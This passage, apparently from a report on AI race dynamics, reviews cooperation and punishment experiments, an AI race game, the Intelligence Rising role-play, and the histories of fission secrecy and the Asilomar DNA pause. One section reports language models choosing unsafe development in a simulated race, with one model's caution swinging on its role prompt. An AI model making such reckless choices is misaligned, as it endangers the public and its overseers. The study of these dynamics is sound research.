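Without punishment, contributions usually decline even though most players are not trying to exploit the others. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) trace the decline to people who will cooperate if others do, but want to give slightly less than the others. When many people do this, the average contribution falls each round. An informal norm that AI companies should be "about as careful as everyone else" could erode in the same way, without any company deciding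 to abandon it.

### Punishing the people who cooperate

People can also punish those who cooperate. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar game with 1,120 undergraduates from 16 participant pools around the world, mostly one per city. Players again had 20 tokens a round and stayed in the same group of four for ten rounds. Here, each token a player spent on punishment took three from the target.

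In every city, some players punished people who had contributed at least as much as they did. This was rare in Boston and Melbourne but common in Muscat and Athens, where contributions were no higher with punishment than without it.

| City | Average contribution without punishment (of 20) | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
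| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 groups, though the statistical evidence was weak in some of those. Without punishment, Melbourne's students were the least cooperative, so a group's initial generosity did not reliably predict punishment's effect.

Revenge is a likely cause of the punishment of cooperators. Players who had been punished spent more on punishing cooperators in the next round, perhaps guessing that the cooperators were responsible. Punishment of cooperators was heavier in countries with a weaker rule of law and in countries where more people excused tax evasion and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal punishment and formal law work best together. The comparison covers only students from 16 places, and it cannot show that a stronger rule of law would have changed how they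 played.

The models of punishment in the previous section assume that careful developers punish careless ones. If careless developers can retaliate, enforcing the norm becomes risky. A company that publicly criticizes a rival's testing, or an employee who reports a lapse, is in much the same position as a generous player in Athens. This is a reason to leave punishment to a regulator or another body that the offender can't easily retaliate against.

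### A shared catastrophe

In a standard public goods game, each contribution helps a little, whatever the others give. Avoiding a catastrophe can be different, because restraint that falls slightly short may be no better than none. Manfred Milinski and colleagues designed a game in 2008 to model this. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the rules. Six players start with €40 each and pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches €120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, they risk losing all of it.

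The fair share is €20 each. The table compares what a player can expect to keep if everybody pays that share with what they can expect to keep if nobody pays. It also gives Milinski and colleagues' results for ten groups at each level of risk.

| Chance of losing everything if the group misses the target | All pay their share | Nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
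| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

It makes sense that groups failed when the risk of disaster was 10%, since players did better by keeping their money. That does not explain why groups failed when the risk was 90%. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* notes that groups often narrowly missed the target, so they had paid most of the cost and still faced the disaster.

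*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that results in a similar game improved, even in culturally mixed groups, when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. The messages did not sway the real free riders, but they helped cooperative players keep contributing when the group had fallen behind.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

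*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested what happens when players, unlike Milinski's, don't know exactly how much they have to raise. Groups of ten players could exchange proposals and non-binding pledges before contributing. Some groups knew that 150 contributions would prevent the catastrophe, while others knew only that the number was between 100 and 200.

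Barrett and Dannenberg found that collective action was "virtually assured" when participants knew the threshold for catastrophe, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't. Uncertainty about how much damage the catastrophe would do made little difference.

An example with Milinski's numbers shows why. Suppose the target is known to be €120 and everyone else has paid €20. A player who also pays €20 keeps €20 for certain. A player who pays only €18 causes the group to fail and has a 10% chance of keeping €22, worth €2.20 on average, so nobody has a reason to hold back. Now suppose the target is equally likely to be any amount from €60 to €180. If everyone pays €20, the group has an even chance of success and each player can expect to keep €11.00. A player who holds back €2 makes failure only 1.7 percentage points more likely and raises their own expected earnings to €11.77. Every player has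 this same incentive, so the assurance game has become a prisoner's dilemma.

In this example, the range would have to be narrower than about €18 before we could safely expect everyone to pay enough, so halving the uncertainty from €120 to €60 would not restore cooperation. Barrett and Dannenberg found a dividing line of this kind in a follow-up experiment in 2014. Groups often avoided the catastrophe when the uncertainty was small, and almost always failed when it was large.

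AI developers are in the uncertain version of the game. Nobody knows which level of skill at hacking, persuasion or automated research would make a model catastrophically dangerous, or whether a single level exists. Each company can reason that its next model will probably be safe, and each may be right to think so even though the companies together are taking a large risk. The pacing model in the previous section avoids this problem by assuming both firms know where the safety threshold is.

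The result suggests that AI companies could cooperate without agreeing on how bad a disaster would be, provided they roughly agreed on where the danger began. Research into where capabilities become dangerous could therefore help cooperation as well as safety, but perhaps only once it is quite precise. Companies could also agree on an artificial line, such as a particular score on a test of hacking ability. Everyone would then know when to stop, but crossing the line would not itself cause a catastrophe, so the agreement would need another penalty to replace the fear that kept Barrett and Dannenberg's players cooperating.

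Cooperation may also be harder in AI than in these games. In the climate games, generous players can make up for a stingy one, but if one company builds a dangerous AI system, restraint by all the others may not prevent the harm.

### Following what others do, and tipping a convention

In *Do the Right Thing: But Only if Others Do So* (2009), Bicchieri and Erte Xiao separated the two expectations behind a norm, which are what people think others do and what they think others approve of. Players divided money between themselves and a stranger who had no say. Before choosing, some learned how most earlier players had behaved, some learned what most people thought was right, and some learned both. When the two conflicted, players followed what others had done.

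The experiment suggests that if researchers see their peers endorse caution in public statements but race anyway, most will race too. Evidence that a rival had delayed a model would probably encourage caution more than another signature on a declaration would. But the experiment can't show how large the difference would be, because deciding whether to keep money from a stranger is much simpler than deciding whether to release a model.

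Norms may also become stronger when people feel threatened. Aron Szekely and colleagues ran a collective-risk game in Spain in 2018 and measured both kinds of expectation. According to *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas*, groups of six played one round a day for 28 days. Each player received 100 points a day, and the group had to spend 300 to avert a disaster. Szekely and colleagues found that higher risk produced stronger norms of cooperation, which then held up better when the risk changed. If this applies to AI, a norm established while people are worried could persist after they stop worrying.

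In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Damon Centola and colleagues studied how a minority can replace an established convention. They recruited 194 people online, in ten groups of 20 to 30. Players in changing pairs tried to give the same name to a pictured face, gaining money if they matched and losing money if they did not. Once a group had settled on a name, the experimenters added people who always used a different one. Minorities of about a quarter of the group or more changed the name, and smaller ones did not.

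A quarter is close to the third of states that Finnemore and Sikkink suggested as the tipping point for international norms, but it applies to AI companies no better than their figure does. In Centola's game, both names were equally good, and players wanted to use whichever one their next partner would use. A company whose rivals all slow down may still want to go faster. The result fits research customs that are easy to adopt once others have, such as a common format for reporting safety tests. It would fit a norm of delay only if the companies were already in something like an assurance game, where each prefers to delay if the others do.

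### People and language models in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a game presented as a technological race between two companies. Of 471 people recruited online, 340 finished. They received £2 for about 20 minutes and could earn a bonus of up to £5.

In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved a company forward one step, while unsafe development moved it one and a half steps and paid more for the round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onward had a 20% chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. A winner who had always played unsafe faced the maximum risk of losing everything, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version. A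 winner who had played unsafe half the time faced half that risk, and the loser faced none.

The table shows the expected earnings in a race of nine rounds, which is the average length under these rules. It also shows the share of people's choices that were unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe choices by real players |
|---|---|---|---|
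| 10% | 59 units | 61 units | 64% |
| 60% | 59 units | 27 units | 56% |
| 90% | 59 units | 7 units | 56% |

At the two higher risk levels, both players would have done much better if both had chosen safe development, yet players chose unsafe development more than half the time. The prize helps explain why. Against a rival who is always safe, a player who makes a single unsafe choice in nine rounds wins the whole 100 units instead of half. Even in the most dangerous version, that choice carries only a 10% chance of losing everything.

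Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before collecting data that people would choose more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their general taste for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers later added a version with a maximum risk of 10%, and people took more risks in it. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that the rival's last move was the most reliable predictor of a player's choice. In one of their simpler models, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had played unsafe.

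The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind made more unsafe choices when both players had been safe in the previous round, but the difference was barely statistically significant in one of the two fullest models and not significant in the other. After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern tended to disappear or reverse. The finding about rivals is more convincing and agrees with Bicchieri and Xiao's, but it also came from an unplanned analysis, so researchers should repeat the experiment to test it.

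Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same race. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen unsafe development 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Most of the models also tended to repeat a few patterns of play, whereas the people used many, but the play of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was more varied and harder to classify.

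These numbers are weak evidence of how companies would behave, and they may not measure the models' attitudes to safety either. Pham and colleagues tested whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time. It also played safe in every round when the game was about technology, but played unsafe up to a third of the time when other stories accompanied the same payoffs. Larger models may understand the game better, but Pham and colleagues did not test this.

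In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano's choices also depended on its instructions. When it was in the lead, it chose unsafe development in 6% of its turns if told that it represented a cautious executive, and in 63% if told that the executive was a risk-taker. If companies let such agents make development decisions, the agents' caution could depend heavily on who wrote their instructions.

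### Role-playing the race

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about the development of very powerful AI. It is less controlled than an experiment but simulates a richer situation, with governments, spying, secret research and negotiation. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues report on 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

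Most games had 8 to 12 players, in four teams representing the United States, China and two technology companies. In each turn, the teams chose up to two policy actions and divided their research effort among projects, in secret if they wished. A facilitator decided the outcomes of these choices. If a team deployed the most advanced kind of AI, a dice roll helped decide whether it was safe. The odds were better if the teams had done more safety research. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

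Company teams often told governments that safety was important while neglecting it in their own research. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and when one did, at least one important team usually broke it. In almost all games, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team a chance to delay, but no team ever delayed because of an imminent safety concern. Good outcomes nearly always required coordination between rivals.

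No team delayed, even though many players already worried about AI risk. The game itself may have encouraged them to go ahead. Teams had conditions for winning, nobody would really die, and the game was about to end, so a team that waited could miss its only chance to deploy. Facilitators also secretly asked each party to an agreement whether it wanted to cheat, which may have given some players the idea.

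The 43 games are also less independent as evidence than their number might suggest, because the three facilitators helped to design the game, judged the players' actions and wrote the paper. They had written records for only 17 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. The games are useful for finding ways an agreement could fail, such as secret research or a change of president, but they can't show how often real agreements would fail.

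### From small sums to large companies

In the Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?*, Milinski defends using such games to study climate negotiations. He grants that real negotiations are more complex but argues that the game captures the basic interaction. This is a good reason to take the mechanisms seriously, but a weaker reason to expect effects of the same size among AI companies.

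Some differences could make cooperation easier for companies than for the students in the experiments. There are only a few frontier developers, they deal with each other repeatedly, and they know who their rivals are. Fehr and Gächter's most cooperative groups were also small and stable, but their members were anonymous. Companies can also write contracts, hire inspectors and ask governments for rules, which the students could not do.

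Secrecy makes it harder for AI companies to punish rivals that break norms. Fehr and Gächter's players immediately saw exactly what everyone had contributed, before deciding whom to punish. A rival's safety work is much harder to see, and a company that can't tell who cheated may punish the wrong rival or nobody. Punishment was also unusually easy in the laboratory, where a player could destroy another's earnings for the round by pressing a few keys. An AI company can criticize a rival or refuse to work with it, but this may do little damage to a rival with plenty of money and customers.

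The effect of larger stakes is harder to predict. They increase both what a company gains by cheating and what it loses in a disaster, and cooperation becomes easier only if the losses grow enough relative to the gains. Executives may not bear those losses in the same proportion as everyone else. A student in an experiment can spend a few tokens to punish someone out of anger, but an executive who gives up revenue to punish a rival has to justify it to investors, who may prefer someone less principled. No one in the experiments with paid players was deciding on behalf of owners who could replace them.

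The most important gap is that neither kind of game combines punishment with a race. Public goods games, which produced the encouraging results on punishment, offer no prize for beating the other players. The race experiment offered such a prize, but its players could not talk, punish each other or make binding promises, any of which might have restrained the race. An accident also hurt only the winner. Fernández Domingos and Han propose adding transparency, commitments, monitoring, liability or a coordinated slowdown to their race. Such experiments could show whether people will still pay to enforce a norm when doing so might lose them first place.

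## Voluntary restraint in nuclear physics and genetics

Physicists in 1939 and geneticists in 1974 had more at stake than players in a paid experiment, who give up a few dollars when they cooperate. The scientists risked losing credit for major discoveries, and some believed that many lives depended on what they did. The physicists first failed to keep a dangerous line of research out of print, then succeeded about a year later. The geneticists agreed to a moratorium, a halt to a defined kind of research, and then replaced it with safety rules. Both cases show how scientists behaved under real pressure, but it is hard to tell which circumstances mattered, because we can't observe, for example, what the physicists would have done without the approaching war.

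### The attempt to keep fission quiet

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each split released more neutrons, these could split other nuclei in a chain reaction and release an enormous amount of energy. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933 and had assigned a patent on the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. By 1939 he was in New York and feared that Germany would build a bomb. The crucial unknown was how many neutrons each fission released, and Szilard wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep the answer secret.

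Szilard first had to persuade Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%, and their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

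In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart reconstructed what happened next from letters, cables and interviews. On February 2, 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris group was the most likely to make the same measurements. He raised the idea of withholding results and promised to send a cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about fission research without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, so the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

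Fermi's and Szilard's groups at Columbia had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review*. Fermi believed publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's view that they should wait, and the journal held the papers. When the French result appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would show whether a chain reaction was likely.

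On March 31, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a proposal to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists supported the plan. Niels Bohr agreed to it, although he doubted that secrecy would work, and a rival group in Washington promised to withhold future papers. Joliot-Curie refused. On April 22 his group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and the Columbia groups published too.

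The refusal had several causes. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists and, like Fermi and Bohr, thought that a bomb was many years away. The French also feared losing credit, and with it funding for nuclear power, if anybody else published first. They doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the American government's official history, attributes the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review* from before all the Americans had joined the pact. The cables that Weart quotes give a slightly different reason, an American press report about the Washington group's work. But that work concerned a side effect of fission that Szilard considered harmless, and the group had since agreed to cooperate.

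A similar mistake helped to end secrecy at Columbia. Rabi found that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, already knew the group's results, and concluded that they had leaked. But Szilard had told Goldhaber in confidence, and Goldhaber had kept the secret. According to Szilard, this misunderstanding led George Pegram, the head of the physics department, to decide to publish. In both cases, people thought others were breaking the agreement when they were keeping it. Such mistakes can destroy cooperation even if nobody cheats, though correcting them might not have stopped Joliot-Curie, who had other reasons to publish.

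It is unclear how much delay silence would have caused. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of a chain reaction independently within about a week, so others would soon have had the idea too. Measuring how many neutrons fission released was much harder. Weart found that only the Paris and Columbia laboratories were doing that kind of experiment, so the two groups could have kept the number secret, at least for a while. After the French published it, physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

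### Why secrecy worked a year later

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission. American scientists mostly continued, though Szilard persuaded a few colleagues to hold papers back. He also withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor and used it to bargain with the American government. He planned to publish it unless the government both asked him not to and took some action on uranium. At a meeting in April 1940, he got no more than an admiral's suggestion that the scientists might censor themselves.

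Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, to control publication on fission. He wrote to journal editors proposing that they send him fission papers before printing them. A subcommittee of six, including Pegram and Eugene Wigner, an ally of Szilard, then advised on whether each paper should appear. Weart dates the proposal to around the beginning of June 1940, while the official history puts it in April. In mid-June, the *Physical Review* published a paper on the creation of neptunium, the first step toward plutonium, and the protests that followed helped settle the argument in favor of secrecy. Within a few weeks, Breit's committee controlled all American publication on fission. The secrecy extended to plutonium, whose discoverers' letters to the *Physical Review* stayed unpublished until after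 the war, according to a review in *Inference* of Alex Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*.

The arrangement was still voluntary, and the war explains much of its success. The physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier but now felt that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". The war also removed the problem of Joliot-Curie. French and British scientists were already keeping quiet, so Americans who did the same had less reason to fear losing credit to a foreign rival.

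Breit's plan was also better designed for cooperation. In 1939, Szilard's friends had to persuade laboratories one at a time, and each laboratory had to guess what the others would do. In 1940, the editors screened papers, so an author could not easily defy the plan by publishing in an American journal. Breit had the standing of the National Academy behind him, whereas Szilard had been a guest at Columbia. Breit also expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit, so physicists gave up less by cooperating. Szilard had come to see that sacrifice as an obstacle, and had suggested paying young physicists extra if they gave up publications that could have made their names.

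The official history calls the system "very successful", but adds that the committee soon had few papers to review, because most physicists joined war work and stopped submitting them. The committee therefore had to enforce the restraint only briefly before the government took over the research. This case is evidence that journals can enforce a norm that most scientists in a field have come to accept, but not that they can do so for years against scientists who want to publish.

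### What the secrecy did to the German program

Szilard's main aim was to slow Germany down. He persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element suitable for bombs, later named plutonium. But withholding it gained little time, because Ord reports that German scientists worked this out for themselves by July 1940, about two months later.

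The stronger case concerns graphite. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many. In spring 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made graphite, a form of carbon, a promising moderator. Fermi "really lost his temper" when Szilard asked him to keep this quiet, but Pegram persuaded him to. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite in January 1941 and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

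Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute the idea that Bothe's mistake deprived Germany of a usable moderator. They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern values for carbon. The table shows how readily each material absorbs neutrons, in millibarns (lower is better), and the amount of boron that would absorb as many neutrons as its impurities do. Boron absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few parts per million matter.

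| Material | Absorption, wartime value | Absorption, corrected | Boron equivalent, parts per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| German (Siemens) graphite | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| American graphite, early grade (AGX) | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| American graphite, purer coke (Speer) | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| American graphite, purer coke and extra heating (AGOT) | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | – | 3.2 | 0 |

Impurities in the Siemens graphite absorbed about five times as many neutrons as those in the best American grade (4.5 millibarns against 0.9). Bothe tried to measure their effect by burning a sample and testing the ash. The ash absorbed little, so he concluded that the carbon itself was responsible. But some of the boron impurity had escaped as gas during the burning, in a way that chemists did not understand until the 1950s. He was wrong about carbon but right that the graphite he had was impractical.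 American manufacturers could use very pure petroleum coke, while Germany's imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940.

The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too. *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program* (2025), a summary by EPJ H, the journal that published the work of Park and colleagues, reports that Fermi got equally discouraging results in January 1941 and that a source of low-boron coke was found only later that year. Fermi already knew the secret 1940 measurement, so knowing it was not enough to make graphite work.

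Publication could still have helped Germany. Werner Heisenberg had predicted in 1939 that carbon's neutron absorption cross-section would be about 3 millibarns, and a published American measurement supporting him would have suggested that impurities were the problem. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months of Bothe's experiment, and Germany would still have needed a purer material. Ord also notes that Soviet scientists published graphite's properties in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and apparently no one in Germany noticed. The secrecy about graphite therefore probably mattered less than Weart thought, although historians still disagree about what German graphite could have done.

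This fits the conclusion of Katja Grace, who studied Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she found that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may not have mattered much because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Grace also concludes that Joliot-Curie's publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programs. Weart more cautiously, and probably more accurately, credits the French paper with starting official research into nuclear energy.

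Secrecy also caused problems. Soviet scientists guessed that the United States was working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists disappeared from the journals. Later, under government secrecy, officials ordered the chemist Harold Urey not to discuss uranium separation with Fermi and Szilard. Szilard believed that this kept American physicists from realizing that a uranium bomb was practical until the British told them. A rule against sharing dangerous results can therefore hide useful information from the people it is meant to help, and AI companies could have the same difficulty if they keep their safety problems secret.

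### The geneticists' pause

Recombinant DNA is made by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1972, Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to bacterial DNA. The laboratory next planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) recounts how the scientist Robert Pollack heard about the plan from Berg's student and telephoned Berg to object. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and put the experiment on hold.

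At the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to combine DNA from almost any two organisms. Some participants immediately warned of the dangers. On the last morning, the participants voted overwhelmingly to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and a smaller majority voted to publish the request in *Science*. The Academy appointed a committee of scientists chaired by Berg.

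The committee published its own letter in July 1974. It asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until they could assess the dangers better. The first would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The second would put DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria. The committee asked only for care with a third kind, which involved other animal DNA. Sheldon Krimsky's history makes this distinction, although Grace, who quotes it in her notes, describes all three as delayed. The committee kept the list short partly so that other scientists would accept it.

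The pause lasted about seven months, until the conference the letter had called for. About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. Most were scientists, but lawyers, government officials and a large group of journalists also came. On the last evening, the law professor Roger Dworkin explained the legal liability scientists and their institutions might face if their experiments hurt somebody. This frightened many participants and encouraged them to agree on recommendations the next day.

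The conference matched precautions to the risks of each kind of experiment instead of asking whether recombinant DNA was safe in general. It proposed four levels of precaution, with stricter ones for more dangerous experiments, and said that a further class of experiments should not be done yet. Physical containment used protective equipment and restricted laboratories to keep organisms in. Biological containment used weakened bacteria that were meant to die if they escaped. Scientists could resume most of their work because they could make an experiment acceptable by adding precautions instead of abandoning it.

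### From guidelines to conditions on funding

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American biomedical research, turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. An NIH advisory committee interpreted and revised them. A scientist who ignored the guidelines could now lose laboratory funding, a much stronger sanction than the disapproval of colleagues. Companies did not depend on NIH grants and were free to ignore the guidelines, but Grace reports that they apparently followed them more rigorously than most academic laboratories did. She mentions social pressure, companies' strong incentives to comply and their larger budgets for safety.

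Grace writes that scientists universally observed the 1974 pause, but her evidence is a statement by Berg, who had led the call for it. The claim about companies rests partly on David Baltimore, another organizer, who said of the NIH committee that "everyone in the industry obeyed every RAC recommendation". Both men knew the field well, but they had reason to remember their project as a success. Since nobody enforced the pause, a scientist who broke it quietly might have escaped notice.

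The best-known breaches of the NIH guidelines came after the pause. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco cloned a rat insulin gene using a carrier that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The public learned of the breach only months later, and senators questioned members of the university, but the result was mainly embarrassment. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles treated two patients abroad with recombinant genes without the university's approval. He lost a leadership post and NIH funding, which showed that the agency was willing to punish a serious violation.

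Scientists relaxed the rules as they learned more. The guidelines provided for regular review, and after several years and a huge number of experiments, nothing seriously harmful had happened. NIH has revised the guidelines nearly 30 times. In 1995, Berg and his fellow organizer Maxine Singer wrote that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and that good high schools taught some of them. A rule that can be relaxed as evidence comes in is easier for skeptics to accept, because if they think the danger is small, they can expect the rule to be loosened. This would work less well for AI if the next generation of models arrives before the evidence does.

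### Criticisms of Asilomar

Some critics thought Asilomar did too little, and others thought it did too much. Krimsky objected that the participants assessed only the experiments they wanted to do and neglected commercial uses and misuse. At the opening session, Baltimore had excluded biological weapons and the ethics of human genetic engineering from the agenda. Berg replied that the scientists had no control over germ warfare and that it was better to concentrate on the immediate issue. He and Baltimore think the narrow agenda made agreement possible, and they doubt that such a conference could settle disputes mainly about values, such as the one over stem cells.

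Their defense convincingly explains how to reach agreement, but it is not a convincing reason to leave the excluded topics alone afterward. Participants at the fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 discussed biological weapons and organisms meant for release into the environment. In *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, an organizer of the discussions on released organisms argues that much of the thinking after 1975 equated containment with safety. Equating the two does not help with a crop or microbe meant to live outdoors. AI developers face a similar limit, because testing a model in a sealed environment cannot settle whether it is safe to release to millions of people.

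The scientists were also judging their own work. Berg, Singer and James Watson noticed that researchers thought their own experiments were safe while worrying about everyone else's. Pollack, whose call had started the process, admitted that he would probably have rationalized away the danger if his own work had been at stake. Critics complained that the organizers left out experts in public health and the environment. Many participants also wanted to avoid government regulation, which gave them a reason to look more united and in control than they were. According to Krimsky, this is why the organizers declined to publish one working group's dissent at length.

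Berg argues that openness earned the public's trust. Journalists watched the arguments, and the public saw scientists drawing attention to dangers in their own research. But the journalists could only report the decision and had no vote on it. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further by imposing its own ban on the research and then setting up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists.

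Some scientists in the field complained that Asilomar went too far. Boyer called the conference "a nightmare". Stanley Cohen, who had developed the new technique with Boyer, said that people who disagreed were afraid to speak. The organizers had planned to issue the recommendations as their own statement without a vote, but the participants insisted on one. They supported the recommendations overwhelmingly, with Cohen, Watson and Joshua Lederberg among the few opponents. If Cohen is right, participants agreed about the danger less than the vote suggested. The norm could still have worked, but it might have collapsed quickly once the doubters learned how many others shared their doubts.

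Recombinant DNA turned out to be much safer than many had feared. Grace points out that this does not make the caution a mistake, since it can be reasonable to guard against an unlikely disaster. Scientists still disagree about whether the participants should have known at the time that the risk was low. The precautions helped anyway, because the fast-growing field had attracted people who had never learned to handle microbes safely.

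A more serious problem with treating Asilomar as a model is that the risk was low, so the precautions were never really tested. The weakened bacteria, for instance, proved hardier than their designers had believed. The scientists also never had to decide whether to give up a large part of their field for good. Grace doubts that a shared but unproven sense of moderate danger would have overcome their wish to continue. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists will pause for a few months, but weak evidence that they would stop for years. The developers and researchers who met there in 2017 to agree on principles for AI may need to stop for years.

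### Why the geneticists held together

Each geneticist had less to lose by holding back than Joliot-Curie did. The Berg letter named particular experiments, so scientists knew what they were giving up and could work on other things. They also expected a conference to reconsider the pause within months. A laboratory that complied while another cheated would have lost some time but probably not its place in the field, a situation Askell and colleagues call low exposure.

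Cheating would also have done less damage to the genetics agreement than to the physicists' secrecy. Once Joliot-Curie had published the number of neutrons released per fission, the other physicists had nothing left to hide. A laboratory that carried out a forbidden genetics experiment would have created a danger, but the others would still have reduced the total risk by waiting. In AI, a company that publishes a dangerous model ends everyone else's attempt to withhold it, while each company that tests its own models carefully removes some risk whatever its rivals do. Norms of careful testing should therefore survive a few violations better than norms of secrecy.

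Geneticists could also restrain themselves while debating the risks in public and continuing to publish. Szilard had to ask his colleagues to give up openness for the sake of caution, and Fermi and Joliot-Curie had seen openness as part of being a good scientist.

The field was small, and the signatories of the Berg letter included many of its most respected members, which helped convince others that compliance would be widespread. NIH, the shared funder, did not enforce the pause, so shared funding cannot fully explain why scientists observed it, but it does help to explain why they followed the later guidelines. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* identifies a similar set of favorable conditions from six historical cases, including Szilard's campaign and Asilomar: an obvious risk, a small field, a credible threat of government action, and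 support from gatekeepers and respected scientists. Six cases are too few to show which conditions are essential, especially since several of the conditions tend to occur together.

Commercial pressure was weak in 1974, which may be the most important difference from AI. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that a voluntary consensus like Asilomar's would be harder to reach today because the field is larger and competition and commercial pressures are stronger. Berg thinks people later lost interest in banning the research because it promised profitable products. He advises publicly funded scientists to find common cause with the public before companies have a stake in the outcome, as they already do in AI.

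## Voluntary limits on influenza, embryo-editing and mirror-life research

Since Asilomar, biologists have tried to restrain three other kinds of research, each at a very different stage. Influenza researchers paused experiments that some of them had built their careers on. Geneticists tried to stop anyone from starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo when the editing tools were already cheap and widespread. Researchers who had hoped to create mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules, came out against creating it at least a decade before anyone was likely to succeed. If Berg was right that scientists should act before companies have a stake, the mirror-life researchers should have had the easiest task.

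### Influenza: from a voluntary pause to a funding ban

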